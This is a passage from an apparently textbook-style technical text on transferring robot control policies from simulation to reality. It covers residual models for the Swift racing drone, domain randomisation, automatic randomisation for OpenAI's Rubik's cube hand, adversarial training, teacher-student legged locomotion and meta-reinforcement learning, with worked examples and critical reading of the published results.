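The best-documented example of correcting a simulator with real data is Swift, a drone that raced against three human champions (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*). Pilots in this sport wear headsets that show the view from the drone's camera. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven square gates.

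Swift consists of a perception system and a policy. The perception system estimates the drone's position, speed and orientation from camera images and motion-sensor readings, and corrects the estimate whenever it detects a gate. The policy is a small neural network that turns this estimate, the position of the next gate and its previous action into commands for thrust and rotation. It receives a reward for progress towards the next gate, for keeping the gate in view and for smooth commands, and a penalty for crashing.

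Before the researchers added residual models, the simulator already included the drop in battery voltage under load and reproduced the drone's motor-control software to within 1%. Training then had five steps.

1. **Initial training.** One hundred simulated drones practised in parallel for a total of 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.
2. **Real flights.** The policy flew the real track three times, for about 50 seconds altogether. External motion-capture cameras supplied its position, so it could fly before anyone had corrected for errors in its own perception.
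3. **Residual models.** The researchers compared the recordings with the simulator's predictions and with the perception system's estimates.
4. **Further training.** They added both sets of errors to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.
5. **Racing.** The policy flew with only the sensors and computer on board.

The two residual models differ because the errors did. Errors in the drone's motion were mostly repeatable, so the simulator looks up the five recorded moments most similar to the present one and adds their average error in acceleration. If $N_5(s,c)$ is the set of those moments for state $s$ and commanded thrust $c$, the correction is

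$$a_{\text{res}}(s,c) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i \in N_5(s,c)} a_i.$$

Errors in perception varied from flight to flight. The researchers modelled them with Gaussian processes, which give a range of plausible error curves instead of a single best one. During training, the simulator drew new curves from this range, which exposed the policy to gradual drift that independent random noise would not produce.

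A second round of real flights and training changed the simulated lap time by only 0.02 seconds. Besides the 50 seconds of flight, the researchers had used recorded flights, including data from the race track, to fit the simulator's aerodynamics, and flight logs to fit its model of the motors. Swift was therefore well prepared for this particular track, while the human pilots had a week to practise on it.

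### Swift's record and its limits

Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human. Winning 15 of 25 races supports the claim that Swift raced at champion level, but it isn't strong evidence that Swift was better than the champions. If they were equally good, Swift would still win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five.

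Of Swift's ten losses, four followed a collision with the other drone, four followed one with a gate, and in two Swift was slower. Swift had no information about its opponent, so it always tried to finish in the shortest expected time, whereas a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down and avoid risks.

Kaufmann and colleagues report that Swift had not learned to recover after a crash, while human pilots carry on if the drone still flies. Its perception system also relied on the track looking as it had in training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. The comparison with human pilots was also uneven. Swift had motion sensors that the pilots lacked and responded in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot, but its camera produced only a quarter as many images per second as theirs.

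The researchers compared Swift with three other controllers in simulation to find out whether the real data had helped. One had trained in an idealised simulator, another had trained with randomly varied physics and sensor noise (domain randomisation), and the third followed a route calculated in advance. All four completed the track under ideal conditions. With realistic aerodynamics, realistic perception errors or both, Swift still completed it, but none of the others finished a lap. This comparison favours Swift because the test drew its perception errors from the same model that Swift had trained with. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated one of the tests after giving the other controllers the perception data. Those controllers improved, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

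### A race without motion capture

Swift's method requires access to the track and an expensive motion-capture system to measure the drone's exact position. In April 2025, a competition in Abu Dhabi allowed neither motion capture nor precise measurement of the track, and gave every team the same drone with a single camera. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, from Delft University of Technology. The team trained its policy in a simplified simulator with randomly varied physics, and the policy controlled the motors directly, 500 times a second.

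The Delft drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. The official results give no finishing time for the human pilot in any of those heats, or for either drone in the final, so we can learn little about close racing from the victories. But the drone finished its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, while the fastest human time in the listed heats was 19.14 seconds.

The team still used real data to correct one important quantity, the angle of the camera, which sat on a flexible mount and shifted after crashes and repairs. The rules did not allow an instrument that could have measured this angle, so the team used the gates instead. After each change, the team flew a slow, safe policy around the track. A program then drew the known shapes of the gates where they should appear given the drone's estimated position, and searched for the camera angles at which these drawings best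 overlapped the gates in the recorded images. In one test on real flight data, 40 trials of different angles raised the overlap from 0.64 to 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match.

The drone's real completion times were close to the simulated averages, but simulated crash rates did not predict real ones well because the simulator did not model vision errors accurately. The policy that won the time trial completed five of its seven real flights. Both crashes occurred when vibration and hard turns pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times the acceleration of gravity, making its readings badly wrong. The team then replaced those readings with predictions from a model of the drone's motion, and the drone completed all three remaining flights. In other flights, bent cables interfered with the camera and corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images. The drone could complete the track with half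 its images corrupted, but it crashed in a flight where three quarters were.

### Table tennis and the missing model of people

Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues (2026), in *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*, report another real-world result from April 2025. The policies that control Sony AI's robot Ace during rallies were trained entirely in simulation. The simulator drew the ball's starting position, speed and spin from distributions of recorded real data. The engineers also reduced the reality gap by making the robot easier to simulate. They built its motors and control system to respond almost linearly, with a delay below 5 milliseconds.

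Ace won three of its five matches against elite players, who had each trained intensively for more than ten years. It lost both matches against professionals, winning only one of the seven games. Its cameras and motors were fast enough for it to return balls that had bounced unexpectedly off the net, which is rare and hard to simulate.

The engineers had no adequate model of a human opponent, and without one a simulator cannot determine which shots would win a point. They therefore trained Ace's policies on single shots and rewarded them for returning the ball in a specified way, such as with heavy topspin. Dürr and colleagues consider human behaviour a key obstacle to training such policies in simulation. All seven players were facing Ace for the first time, so the matches do not show how it would do against opponents who had learned its weaknesses.

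## Varying the simulator during training

Engineers can use recordings to correct a simulator only for the conditions they recorded, and they cannot measure in advance every floor a robot will cross or every object it will pick up. Domain randomisation lets them train a policy without these measurements. The training program picks the simulator's settings at random in each episode, so the policy has to work across the whole range of settings. The Delft racing drone learned to fly this way, and some self-play driving policies learned in randomly varied traffic.

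### The procedure and its objective

The method has four steps.

1. The engineers choose which settings to vary. Some are physical, such as mass, friction and motor delay, and others affect what the agent observes, such as lighting and sensor noise.
2. They choose a range for each setting and usually treat all values within it as equally likely.
3. At the start of each episode, the program draws a value for every setting.
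4. The agent acts in the resulting simulator, the training algorithm updates the policy as usual, and the program draws new values for the next episode.

Let $\theta$ be a list of settings, $p(\theta)$ the distribution from which the program draws them, and $J(\pi, \theta)$ the average return of policy $\pi$ under those settings. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return over the draws:

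$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\left[J(\pi, \theta)\right].$$

As an example, consider a robot that pushes boxes across three equally likely floors and can learn one of two pushes.

| Push | Floor A | Floor B | Floor C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 100 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Cautious | 70 | 70 | 60 | 66.7 |

A robot that trained only on floor A would learn the specialised push. Domain randomisation selects the cautious one, which scores 30 points lower on floor A but much higher on B and C. Which push is better in practice depends on how often the robot meets each floor. If floor A has probability $q$ and the other two share the rest equally, the specialised push averages $10 + 90q$ and the cautious push averages $65 + 5q$, so the specialised push is better once $q$ exceeds about 0.65. The engineers' choice of distribution is therefore an assumption about how common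 each floor is in the real world, even if they only meant to express ignorance.

*Phys2Real* (2025) observes that randomised policies often settle on this kind of averaged behaviour, which sacrifices performance for robustness. A robot that could identify the floor it was on, as some adaptive policies can, would score 100, 70 and 60, an average of 76.7.

Randomisation also makes it harder for a policy to exploit a simulator's errors. In the earlier braking example, the car overshot the line because the friction coefficient was 0.9 in the simulator but 0.7 on the real road. If the coefficient varies between 0.6 and 0.9 during training, the car needs up to 34 metres to stop. If the penalty for overshooting is large enough, the policy learns to start braking about 34 metres before the line, which is also enough on the real road. But randomisation does not remove errors shared by every version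 of the simulator. If they all leave out motor delay, for example, a policy can still learn to depend on instant responses.

### Random images and random physics

Much of the early work randomised images. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects in simulated pictures with random textures, lighting and camera positions. A robot arm then used the network to grasp real objects. A year later, in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues varied masses, friction and other physical quantities, and transferred a puck-pushing policy to a real arm.

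In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) measured how much randomizing simulated images can affect a network's accuracy on real ones. They trained networks only on simulated images to estimate the position and orientation of a Rubik's cube from three camera images, then tested them on real images.

| Training pictures | Orientation error, simulated | Orientation error, real | Position error, simulated | Position error, real |
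|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without randomisation | 4.0° | 128.8° | 3.0 mm | 69.4 mm |
| With randomisation | 6.5° | 7.8° | 2.6 mm | 6.5 mm |

Without randomisation, the network estimated orientation more accurately in simulation, but on real pictures it did no better than random guessing, which would be wrong by about 126° on average.

### How automatic randomisation widens the ranges

The early methods kept their ranges fixed throughout training. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) calls this static randomisation and contrasts it with adaptive methods, which change the distribution as the policy learns. Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI developed an adaptive method, automatic domain randomisation, because choosing ranges by hand had required repeated tuning and tests on the robot. They used it to train a human-like robot hand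 to solve a Rubik's cube.

Existing software calculated which faces to turn to solve the puzzle, and the policy learned to carry out two manoeuvres with the hand: flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top, and giving the top face a quarter turn. It earned a reward for progress towards the current goal and 5 points for each completed manoeuvre, and lost 20 points for dropping the cube. Over several months, it accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice.

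Each setting $\theta_i$ has a lower limit $\phi_i^L$ and an upper limit $\phi_i^H$. At first the two limits are equal, at a value calibrated to the real hand, so training begins in a single simulator. The program then widens the ranges.

1. In most episodes, it draws every setting from its current range and trains the policy.
2. In the remaining episodes, it picks one setting at random and fixes it at one of its two limits. It draws the other settings as usual and records how many manoeuvres the hand completes.
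3. When it has enough results for that limit, it averages them. If the average reaches an upper threshold, the program moves the limit outwards by a fixed step. If the average is at or below a lower threshold, it moves the limit inwards. Otherwise the limit stays where it is.
4. It discards those results and continues.

Suppose the simulated cube's width ranges from 55 to 60 millimetres. The program tests the hand on cubes exactly 60 millimetres wide, with the other settings still random. If the hand does well, the upper limit moves to 61. The lower limit moves separately, so if the hand copes with large cubes but drops small ones, the range extends to larger cubes first.

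By the end of training, the cube's width ranged from 49 to 66 millimetres, its mass from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. The researchers varied even gravity, which they expected to stay constant in their laboratory, because they hypothesised that a network with a memory would learn to adjust to whatever physics it encountered if training included more variety than it could memorise.

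They also varied effects that the physics engine did not model, such as delays and slack in the motors. Some of the random sensor errors stayed the same for a whole episode, as the error from a misplaced camera would, and others changed at every step.

Widening the ranges gradually also made learning faster. On a simpler task, turning a block to requested orientations, Akkaya and colleagues compared automatic randomisation with four sets of fixed ranges. The automatic method reached high scores soonest, and the wider the fixed ranges were, the longer training took. The researchers suspect that a hard enough task with wide enough fixed ranges would be impossible to learn from scratch, because an untrained model would almost never succeed and would get too few rewards to learn from.

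### Results on the real hand

The researchers first measured transfer on the block task. A trial ended when the hand had reached 50 orientations in a row, dropped the block or ran out of time. The table gives the average number of orientations reached across 500 trials in simulation and 10 on the real hand.

| Ranges used in training | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
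| Automatic, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, extra large | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, largest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the hand-chosen ranges and the large automatic ones, because both policies trained for the same time with the same learning settings. They scored almost equally in simulation, but the automatic one did about five times as well on the real hand. The other rows mix the effects of wider ranges and longer training, because the small, medium and large policies are snapshots of a single training run, and the policies in the last two rows trained for longer and with more computing power.

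The hand-chosen ranges might also have done better with fresh tuning. OpenAI's earlier policy, which used such ranges, averaged 18.8 on the original equipment. When the researchers reran it after changing the robot and the simulator, it averaged 4.0. Automatic randomisation therefore seems to have been most useful for avoiding repeated tuning by hand.

To compare how much the distributions varied, the researchers averaged the logarithms of the ranges' widths:

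$$H = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of settings. Doubling every range raises $H$ by $\log 2$, or about 0.69. $H$ was 0.393 for the widest distribution in the block task and at most −0.348 for the hand-chosen one. The difference of 0.741 corresponds to ranges about $e^{0.741} \approx 2.1$ times as wide on average.

In each Rubik's cube trial, the hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it, which the researchers considered as difficult as solving it. They used the same random scramble from the official competition software in every trial. It required 43 manoeuvres, including 26 quarter turns of a face. "Half" in the table means that the hand completed at least 22 manoeuvres, including 15 quarter turns. Each policy had 10 trials.

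| Training ranges | How the system sensed the faces' angles | Average manoeuvres | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks' training | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, extra large | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, largest | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic, largest | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

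The first two policies trained for about the same time with the same amount of computing, and neither completed half the scramble in any trial. The successes came after months of training on a larger scale, so the table does not show how much of the improvement was due to automatic randomisation alone. The best policy completed the full scramble in two of its ten trials, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 3% and 56%. The same policy never completed the full scramble when the system had to read the faces' angles from camera images.

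The 60% is the success rate for the first half of this scramble, although a commentary by Irpan (2019) gives it as the rate for average scrambles. The transfer also used some real data, although Irpan describes it as using none. The policy practised only in simulation, but the researchers had recorded the real hand's movements and adjusted the simulated joints to match them, which they found improved performance significantly. They calibrated the simulated cube only roughly and relied on randomisation for the rest.

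Akkaya and colleagues also disturbed the hand while it worked. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it and the cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. None of these disturbances had occurred in training. According to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the hand could still carry out most flips and turns in every case, though not as well as usual. The researchers did not measure success rates in these tests, so the tests show that the policy could tolerate some unfamiliar conditions, but not how reliably.

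### Training against an adversary

A good average can include very poor results under rare settings. If those results matter most, engineers can maximise the worst score instead:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; J(\pi, \theta),$$

where $\Theta$ is the set of settings that the policy must withstand. The cautious push's worst score is 60 and the specialised push's is 0, so both objectives favour the cautious push. They would disagree about a third push that scored 65 on every floor. Its average is slightly lower than the cautious push's 66.7, but its worst score is higher.

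Trying every possible disturbance is impractical, so a second program can learn to find harmful ones. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lerrel Pinto and colleagues trained an adversary to apply forces to a simulated robot. The adversary's reward was the negative of the robot's, and the two were trained in turns. This is a two-player zero-sum game, so if training reaches an equilibrium, the robot has a guaranteed minimum average score, but only against disturbances the adversary can produce.

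The adversary's strength also needs a limit. If the adversary could create a floor on which every push scores 0, all policies would have the same worst score and the objective would not favor any of them. Selecting levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the policy's score, avoids this problem because regret on such a floor is 0.

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simpler adversary that alters only what the agent observes. At each step, it shifts the observation in the direction that most increases the size of the policy's action. If $\pi(s)$ is the action chosen after observation $s$, the shift is

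$$\delta = \epsilon \, \nabla_s \|\pi(s)\|,$$

where $\epsilon$ sets its strength. Across five simulated control tasks, this training sometimes made policies more robust than ordinary PPO did and often made them less so. The adversary did not push the robot or change its physics, so the results say little about Pinto and colleagues' method.

Akkaya and colleagues used neural networks with random weights to disturb the simulated hand, to represent physical effects that they had not modelled. This takes less computation than training an adversary. The disturbances are varied, but they are not optimized to exploit the policy's weaknesses.

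### Measurement as an alternative

Engineers can also measure the real system to reduce their uncertainty, and then vary the simulator's settings less. If one skid gives an estimate of friction with a standard error of 0.1, a range of two standard errors either side is 0.4 wide. Averaging 16 independent skids reduces the standard error to 0.025 and the width of the range to 0.1. A narrower range allows a more specialised policy, but is more likely to exclude the true value if the measurements share a systematic error or the floor later changes.

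Tests on real walking robots show how useful measurement can be. In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that varying the simulator over too wide a range produces overly conservative policies, while too narrow a range produces policies that transfer badly. They used system identification to estimate a robot's mass, balance and motor behaviour instead of relying on wide ranges.

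After a first fit, the researchers used the estimates to design movements that would reveal the parameters more precisely. They then recorded the robot again and refined the fit. The new movements help because ordinary walking may reveal little about some parameters, just as pushing a box at constant speed did not reveal its mass.

The researchers trained policies with the refined parameters and tested them on a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a humanoid Unitree G1. The Go2 carried a load of 4.7 kilograms, about a third of its own weight, and had to jump forwards, jump while turning, and follow commands for speed and body angle. The method outperformed the baselines by 42–63%. This figure covers the whole method, so it does not show how much performance is lost to randomisation. The tests also favoured accurate models, because the policies received no information about the robot's position in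 the room and could not correct for drift.

These robots had fixed bodies and a known load, so measurement was practical. In other tasks, some parts stay the same and others change. *AdaDexTrack* (2026), which trains a robot arm and hand to manipulate objects, combines measurement with randomisation. It estimates each joint's stiffness and damping from recordings of the real robot. It also randomises the system's dynamics, but gives the objects a larger range of masses, friction and bounciness. Measuring the robot and varying what it handles makes sense because the robot is always available for tests, but the next object may be new.

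### When training without noise works better

More variation in training is not always better, although the block-turning results might suggest it is. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found games in which agents did better in a noisy environment if they had trained without the noise. The researchers compare this with a tennis player who learns the basic strokes indoors before playing in the wind.

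The researchers wrote small grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout and created 60 variants: 33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. They changed the layouts, the behaviour of the ghosts or the opposing paddle, and the probabilities with which one state follows another. For this last change, they listed every possible state and added random numbers to the transition function:

$$T_\delta(s_j \mid s_i, a) = \frac{|S|\,T(s_j \mid s_i, a) + \delta_{ij}}{|S| + \sum_k \delta_{ik}}.$$

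Here $T$ is the original transition function, $|S|$ is the number of states, and each $\delta_{ij}$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a spread of 0.1 or 0.5. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The noise allows transitions that are impossible in the original game, so Pac-Man may suddenly appear somewhere else. If the spread is a standard deviation and negative values are replaced with zero, such jumps happen about once every 26 steps with a spread of 0.1 and about once every 6 steps with a spread of 0.5.

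One group of agents trained and took the test in the noisy game. Another trained in the original game and first encountered the noise in the test. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results of 500 agents for each condition. In several variants of all three games, the agents that had trained without noise scored higher. The effect also appeared with more natural changes. Agents that had practised against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents that had practised against teleporting ones.

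In other variants, training in the test environment was still better. To explain the difference, Bono and colleagues recorded which combinations of state and action each group had tried. When both groups had tried nearly the same combinations, the agents trained without noise usually did as well or better. They tended to do worse when the combinations differed substantially, since an agent cannot learn how to act in a position it never reaches.

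The form of the noise may also have helped these agents. In the formula, $\delta_{ij}$ does not depend on the action, so a sudden jump is equally likely whichever way Pac-Man moves. Such jumps make distant rewards less certain, much as a lower discount factor would, but they don't directly favor one move over another. What an agent learns in the game without noise therefore remains mostly correct. A slippery floor, by contrast, changes which push works best.

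Noise makes the right moves harder to learn. After each step, the agents moved their estimate of an action's value 5% of the way towards the latest result. Suppose one action is worth 10 on average and another 9, and individual results have a standard deviation of 10. Each estimate will keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 1.6, however long training lasts, so the agent will often rate the worse action higher. Without noise, it can settle on the better one. This may be why the advantage of training without noise persisted until the agents' scores had levelled off.

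These results come from small games, and most of the agents used a table that stored a separate value for each combination of state and action. The researchers found consistent results when they repeated some of the Pac-Man tests with a DQN, but they still consider it an open question whether the findings extend to deep reinforcement learning. They suggest that robots might also benefit from learning basic skills in simplified settings, but they did not test any physical robots. Automatic randomisation partly fits this suggestion, since it also starts with a single simulator and adds variation only as the policy improves.

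### Sensor noise and changed physics

Zhao and colleagues found that the benefit of training with noise depends on what the noise affects. They used PPO to train a simulated two-legged walker, either in the standard simulator or with one kind of variation. In one condition, physical quantities such as mass, friction and wind changed at every step. In another, these quantities changed only between episodes, as in domain randomisation. The table gives average returns in tests that used the same kind and strength of variation as the varied training.

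| What varied in the test | Trained without variation | Trained with variation |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 2,522 | 3,036 |
| Actions | 2,096 | 3,044 |
| Physics, changing at every step | 3,134 | 3,225 |
| Physics, fixed within an episode | 3,229 | 2,985 |

Training with noisy observations or actions clearly helped. It also helped when the test noise was twice as strong as the training noise. With noisy actions at that strength, policies trained with noise had an average return of 1,952, compared with 920 for those trained without it. Varying the physics did not clearly help the walker.

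Across all five tasks, however, training with varied physics often made policies more robust, sometimes even to noise in observations or actions. Adding noise to observations during training improved robustness in some tasks but made training more likely to fail altogether in others. All of these tests took place in simulation.

One possible reason for the walker's results is that its network had no memory. A policy without memory can still learn a gait that tolerates small random errors in single observations or actions. But a heavier body may need a different gait throughout the episode, and the walker could not accumulate evidence of its weight from one step to the next. The robot hand's network did have a memory.

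## Policies that adapt while they act

A policy with a memory can use the results of its recent actions to infer what conditions it is in and adapt to them, instead of settling for one compromise. In the earlier example, a robot pushes boxes across three equally likely floors, and the cautious push averages 66.7. Suppose each floor has its own best push, which scores 100 there, and the robot can first give the box a gentle push to see how far it slides, losing 5 points. If that is enough to identify the floor, the robot can then use the best push for it and score 95 everywhere. Always using floor A's best push without probing would score higher on average only if more than 94% of the floors were A.

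Real probes give less certain answers. Let $\theta$ be the floor and $h$ the history of actions and observations. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\theta \mid h) \propto p(h \mid \theta)\,p(\theta).$$

Suppose a probed box slides on average 10 centimetres on floor A, 14 on B and 18 on C, with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres on each. A slide of 13 centimetres makes floor B 71% likely, and a second slide of 14 centimetres raises this to 95%. If the wrong push scores 10 on average, probing once beats the cautious push when the robot identifies the floor correctly more than about 69% of the time.

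Engineers usually train a neural network to learn this calculation instead of programming it. They give the network access to its history and train it in varied conditions, as OpenAI did with the Rubik's cube hand. One common training design teaches a network to infer the simulator's hidden settings from sensor readings. Another lets an agent attempt each task several times without erasing its memory between attempts.

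### A teacher that can see the simulator's settings

The first design has had its clearest successes with walking robots. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The controller sensed the robot's joints and the movement of its body but had no camera. When the researchers trained such a policy directly by reinforcement learning, it did not learn to walk up a slope or climb a step, so they divided the training into two stages.

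1. **Teacher.** A first policy learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator that gave it information no real robot has, including the exact shape of the ground around each foot, the friction and the forces on the robot. It compressed this information into a short list of numbers $\bar{l}$ and chose an action $\bar{a}$.
2. **Student.** A second network received only the last two seconds of sensor readings. It controlled the simulated robot, and at every step the program recorded what the teacher would have done in the same situation. Training adjusted the student's own numbers $l$ and action $a$ to minimise

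$$\mathcal{L} = (\bar{a} - a)^2 + (\bar{l} - l)^2.$$

Only the student runs on the real robot. It has to control the simulated robot during the second stage because recordings of the teacher would show mostly smooth walking, so the student would not learn from them what to do after its own mistakes.

Memory made little difference on even slopes but a large difference on steps. A blind robot discovers a step when a front foot hits it, and if its policy has a record of the collision, the robot can then lift its hind legs higher. When the researchers pushed the simulated robot sideways, it strayed 35.5% less from its path with a student policy that had two seconds of memory than with one that had 20 milliseconds.

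The simulated ground was always rigid, yet the real robot walked through mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water. Two robots completed four hour-long missions in an underground robotics contest without a failure of the walking controller. ANYmal also climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres while carrying 10 kilograms, nearly a quarter of its weight, although no simulated robot had carried a load. Adaptation can therefore work in conditions somewhat different from those in training. Mud and branches probably affect the joints in ways that resemble the slips, collisions and pushes in the simulator. But the robot is blind, so it can't detect danger before touching it, and Lee and colleagues note that it will walk off a cliff if commanded to.

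### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, used a similar design, Rapid Motor Adaptation, on a cheaper robot that weighs 12 kilograms. In the simulator, 17 numbers $e_t$ describe the current conditions, such as the load, the friction and the strength of each motor. An encoder $\mu$ compresses them into eight numbers, $z_t = \mu(e_t)$, which the walking policy takes as an input. On the real robot nobody knows $e_t$, so a second network $\phi$ estimates the eight numbers from the last half-second of states $x$ and actions $a$:

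$$\hat{z}_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1}).$$

The network doesn't estimate the 17 original numbers. Different combinations of settings can have the same effect on the robot, as mass and friction did for the pushed box, and the robot needs only enough information to respond. Simulated tests support this choice.

| Policy | Information about the conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One policy trained for all conditions | None | 62.4% |
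| System identification | Estimates of the 17 settings | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | Estimates of the eight numbers | 73.5% |
| Expert | The true eight numbers | 76.2% |

Rapid Motor Adaptation closed about four fifths of the performance gap between the single robust policy and the expert. Estimating all 17 settings worked less well than using the robust policy, which estimates none of them.

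Outdoors, the real robot crossed sand, mud and tall vegetation in every trial. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles and in 70% on the stairs of a hiking trail, although it had never trained on stairs. With its feet wrapped in plastic, it crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of trials. The estimated numbers changed when the robot began to slip and stayed changed while the surface was slippery. Kumar and colleagues attribute some of the failures to sudden drops while going downstairs and to rocks that obstructed several legs at once. The indoor tests had only five trials each, so their success rates are rough.

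### Combining a map with touch

*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) let ANYmal use a map of the ground that it builds from cameras or laser scans. The map is useful but often wrong, because tall grass looks like a solid obstacle and a reflective floor can look like a trench. The researchers therefore trained the student with corrupted maps. In 60% of episodes the errors were ordinary, in 30% the map was badly displaced, and in 10% it contained almost no information.

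The student learned how much to rely on the map. Its network uses the recent history to compute weights $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, then multiplies the map information by them. When the robot stepped on a foam block that looked solid, its estimate of the ground's height dropped as soon as its foot sank in. When the researchers covered the sensors, it bumped into the first stair, revised its estimate and climbed.

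With the map, the robot reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres, while the earlier blind controller began to fail at 20. The robot also walked twice as fast on flat ground as it had with the earlier controller. It completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike without a fall in 78 minutes, while a hiking planner suggests 76 minutes for people. It stopped only to have a shoe refitted and its batteries changed.

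Miki and colleagues also describe the policy's limits. At the edge of a narrow cliff, the map is blank where the sensors' view is blocked. The policy treats the blank area as continuous ground, so the robot may step off without first feeling for the ground with a foot. The robot also can't free a leg from a narrow hole, because that would need movements very different from walking.

### What a student does not learn from its teacher

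The lack of probing may result from the training method. The teacher is given the floor type and never needs to probe, so a student that imitates it has no examples of probing to copy. Suppose three floors are equally common, and the best pushes for them use 10, 20 and 30 newtons. Before its first push, the student has no information about which floor it is on, so it minimises its average squared error by pushing with 20 newtons, which is right for only one of the three. This is less of a problem for walking robots, because every step provides information about the ground even if the policy never probes deliberately.

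*SleepWalking* (2026), which trains blind walking robots in a single stage, raises the related objection that a student may be restricted to the information and behaviour its teacher represents. It adds that the extra stage complicates training and that a student may reach states the teacher's examples did not cover. Letting the student control the simulated robot reduces this last problem.

Robots have also become more agile. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) describes a single policy that lets a four-legged robot cross stairs, hurdles, gaps and stepping stones using only its onboard sensors and computer. Miki and colleagues had earlier named stepping stones as a case where their map gave too little information.

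### Learning across several attempts

The second design gives an agent a reason to experiment. The training program draws a task at random and lets the agent attempt it several times. After each attempt, the program resets the environment but not the agent's memory, and it trains the agent to maximise its total reward across all attempts. An experiment that lowers the reward in the first attempt can therefore be worthwhile if it improves later ones. This is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, or learning how to learn. After training, the network's weights stay fixed and the agent learns only by adding to its memory. Only its first attempt at a new task tests zero-shot transfer.

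Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, used this method to train DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. Its tasks came from XLand, a generator of three-dimensional worlds with varied and often hidden rules. Under one rule, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. Each attempt at a task lasts 10 to 40 seconds. In early attempts the agent tries combinations of objects, some of which lead to dead ends. Once it has found a solution, it carries it out more efficiently in later attempts.

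The agent's final score improved with more attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. In these tests, learning to adapt did not make its first attempts worse, which were as good as those of an agent trained for single attempts.

The researchers also compared the agent with people on 30 hand-designed tasks that were not used in training. Both improved with practice, and the agent improved at least as quickly as people on most tasks. Comparing absolute scores is less reliable, because the human players reported a lag in the controls. People could solve a few tasks that the agent could not, including one that requires using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand's generated tasks. The agent had learned to experiment, but mainly in ways that had earned reward in training.

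In two further experiments, this ability improved with more training tasks and larger networks. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents trained on 200 million, and the difference was greater for larger networks. Increasing the main network from 6 million to 265 million adjustable weights also helped, especially when the agent had several attempts. However, when trained from scratch, the largest network did worse than one with 23 million weights. It overtook the smaller network only after first imitating a small, already trained agent.

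The length of practice in training also mattered. Agents trained with one to six attempts per task stopped improving after about 13 attempts. Agents trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory kept improving for more than half an hour. All of these tests took place inside XLand, so they show adaptation to new rules in a familiar kind of world.

### One controller for many robot bodies

Researchers have since applied the same approach to physical robots. In *LocoFormer*, a paper from the robotics company Skild AI, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on a wide variety of randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy receives no description of its body. Its memory covers up to about 18 seconds and continues after a fall, so it can use what happened in the fall to adapt on the next attempt.

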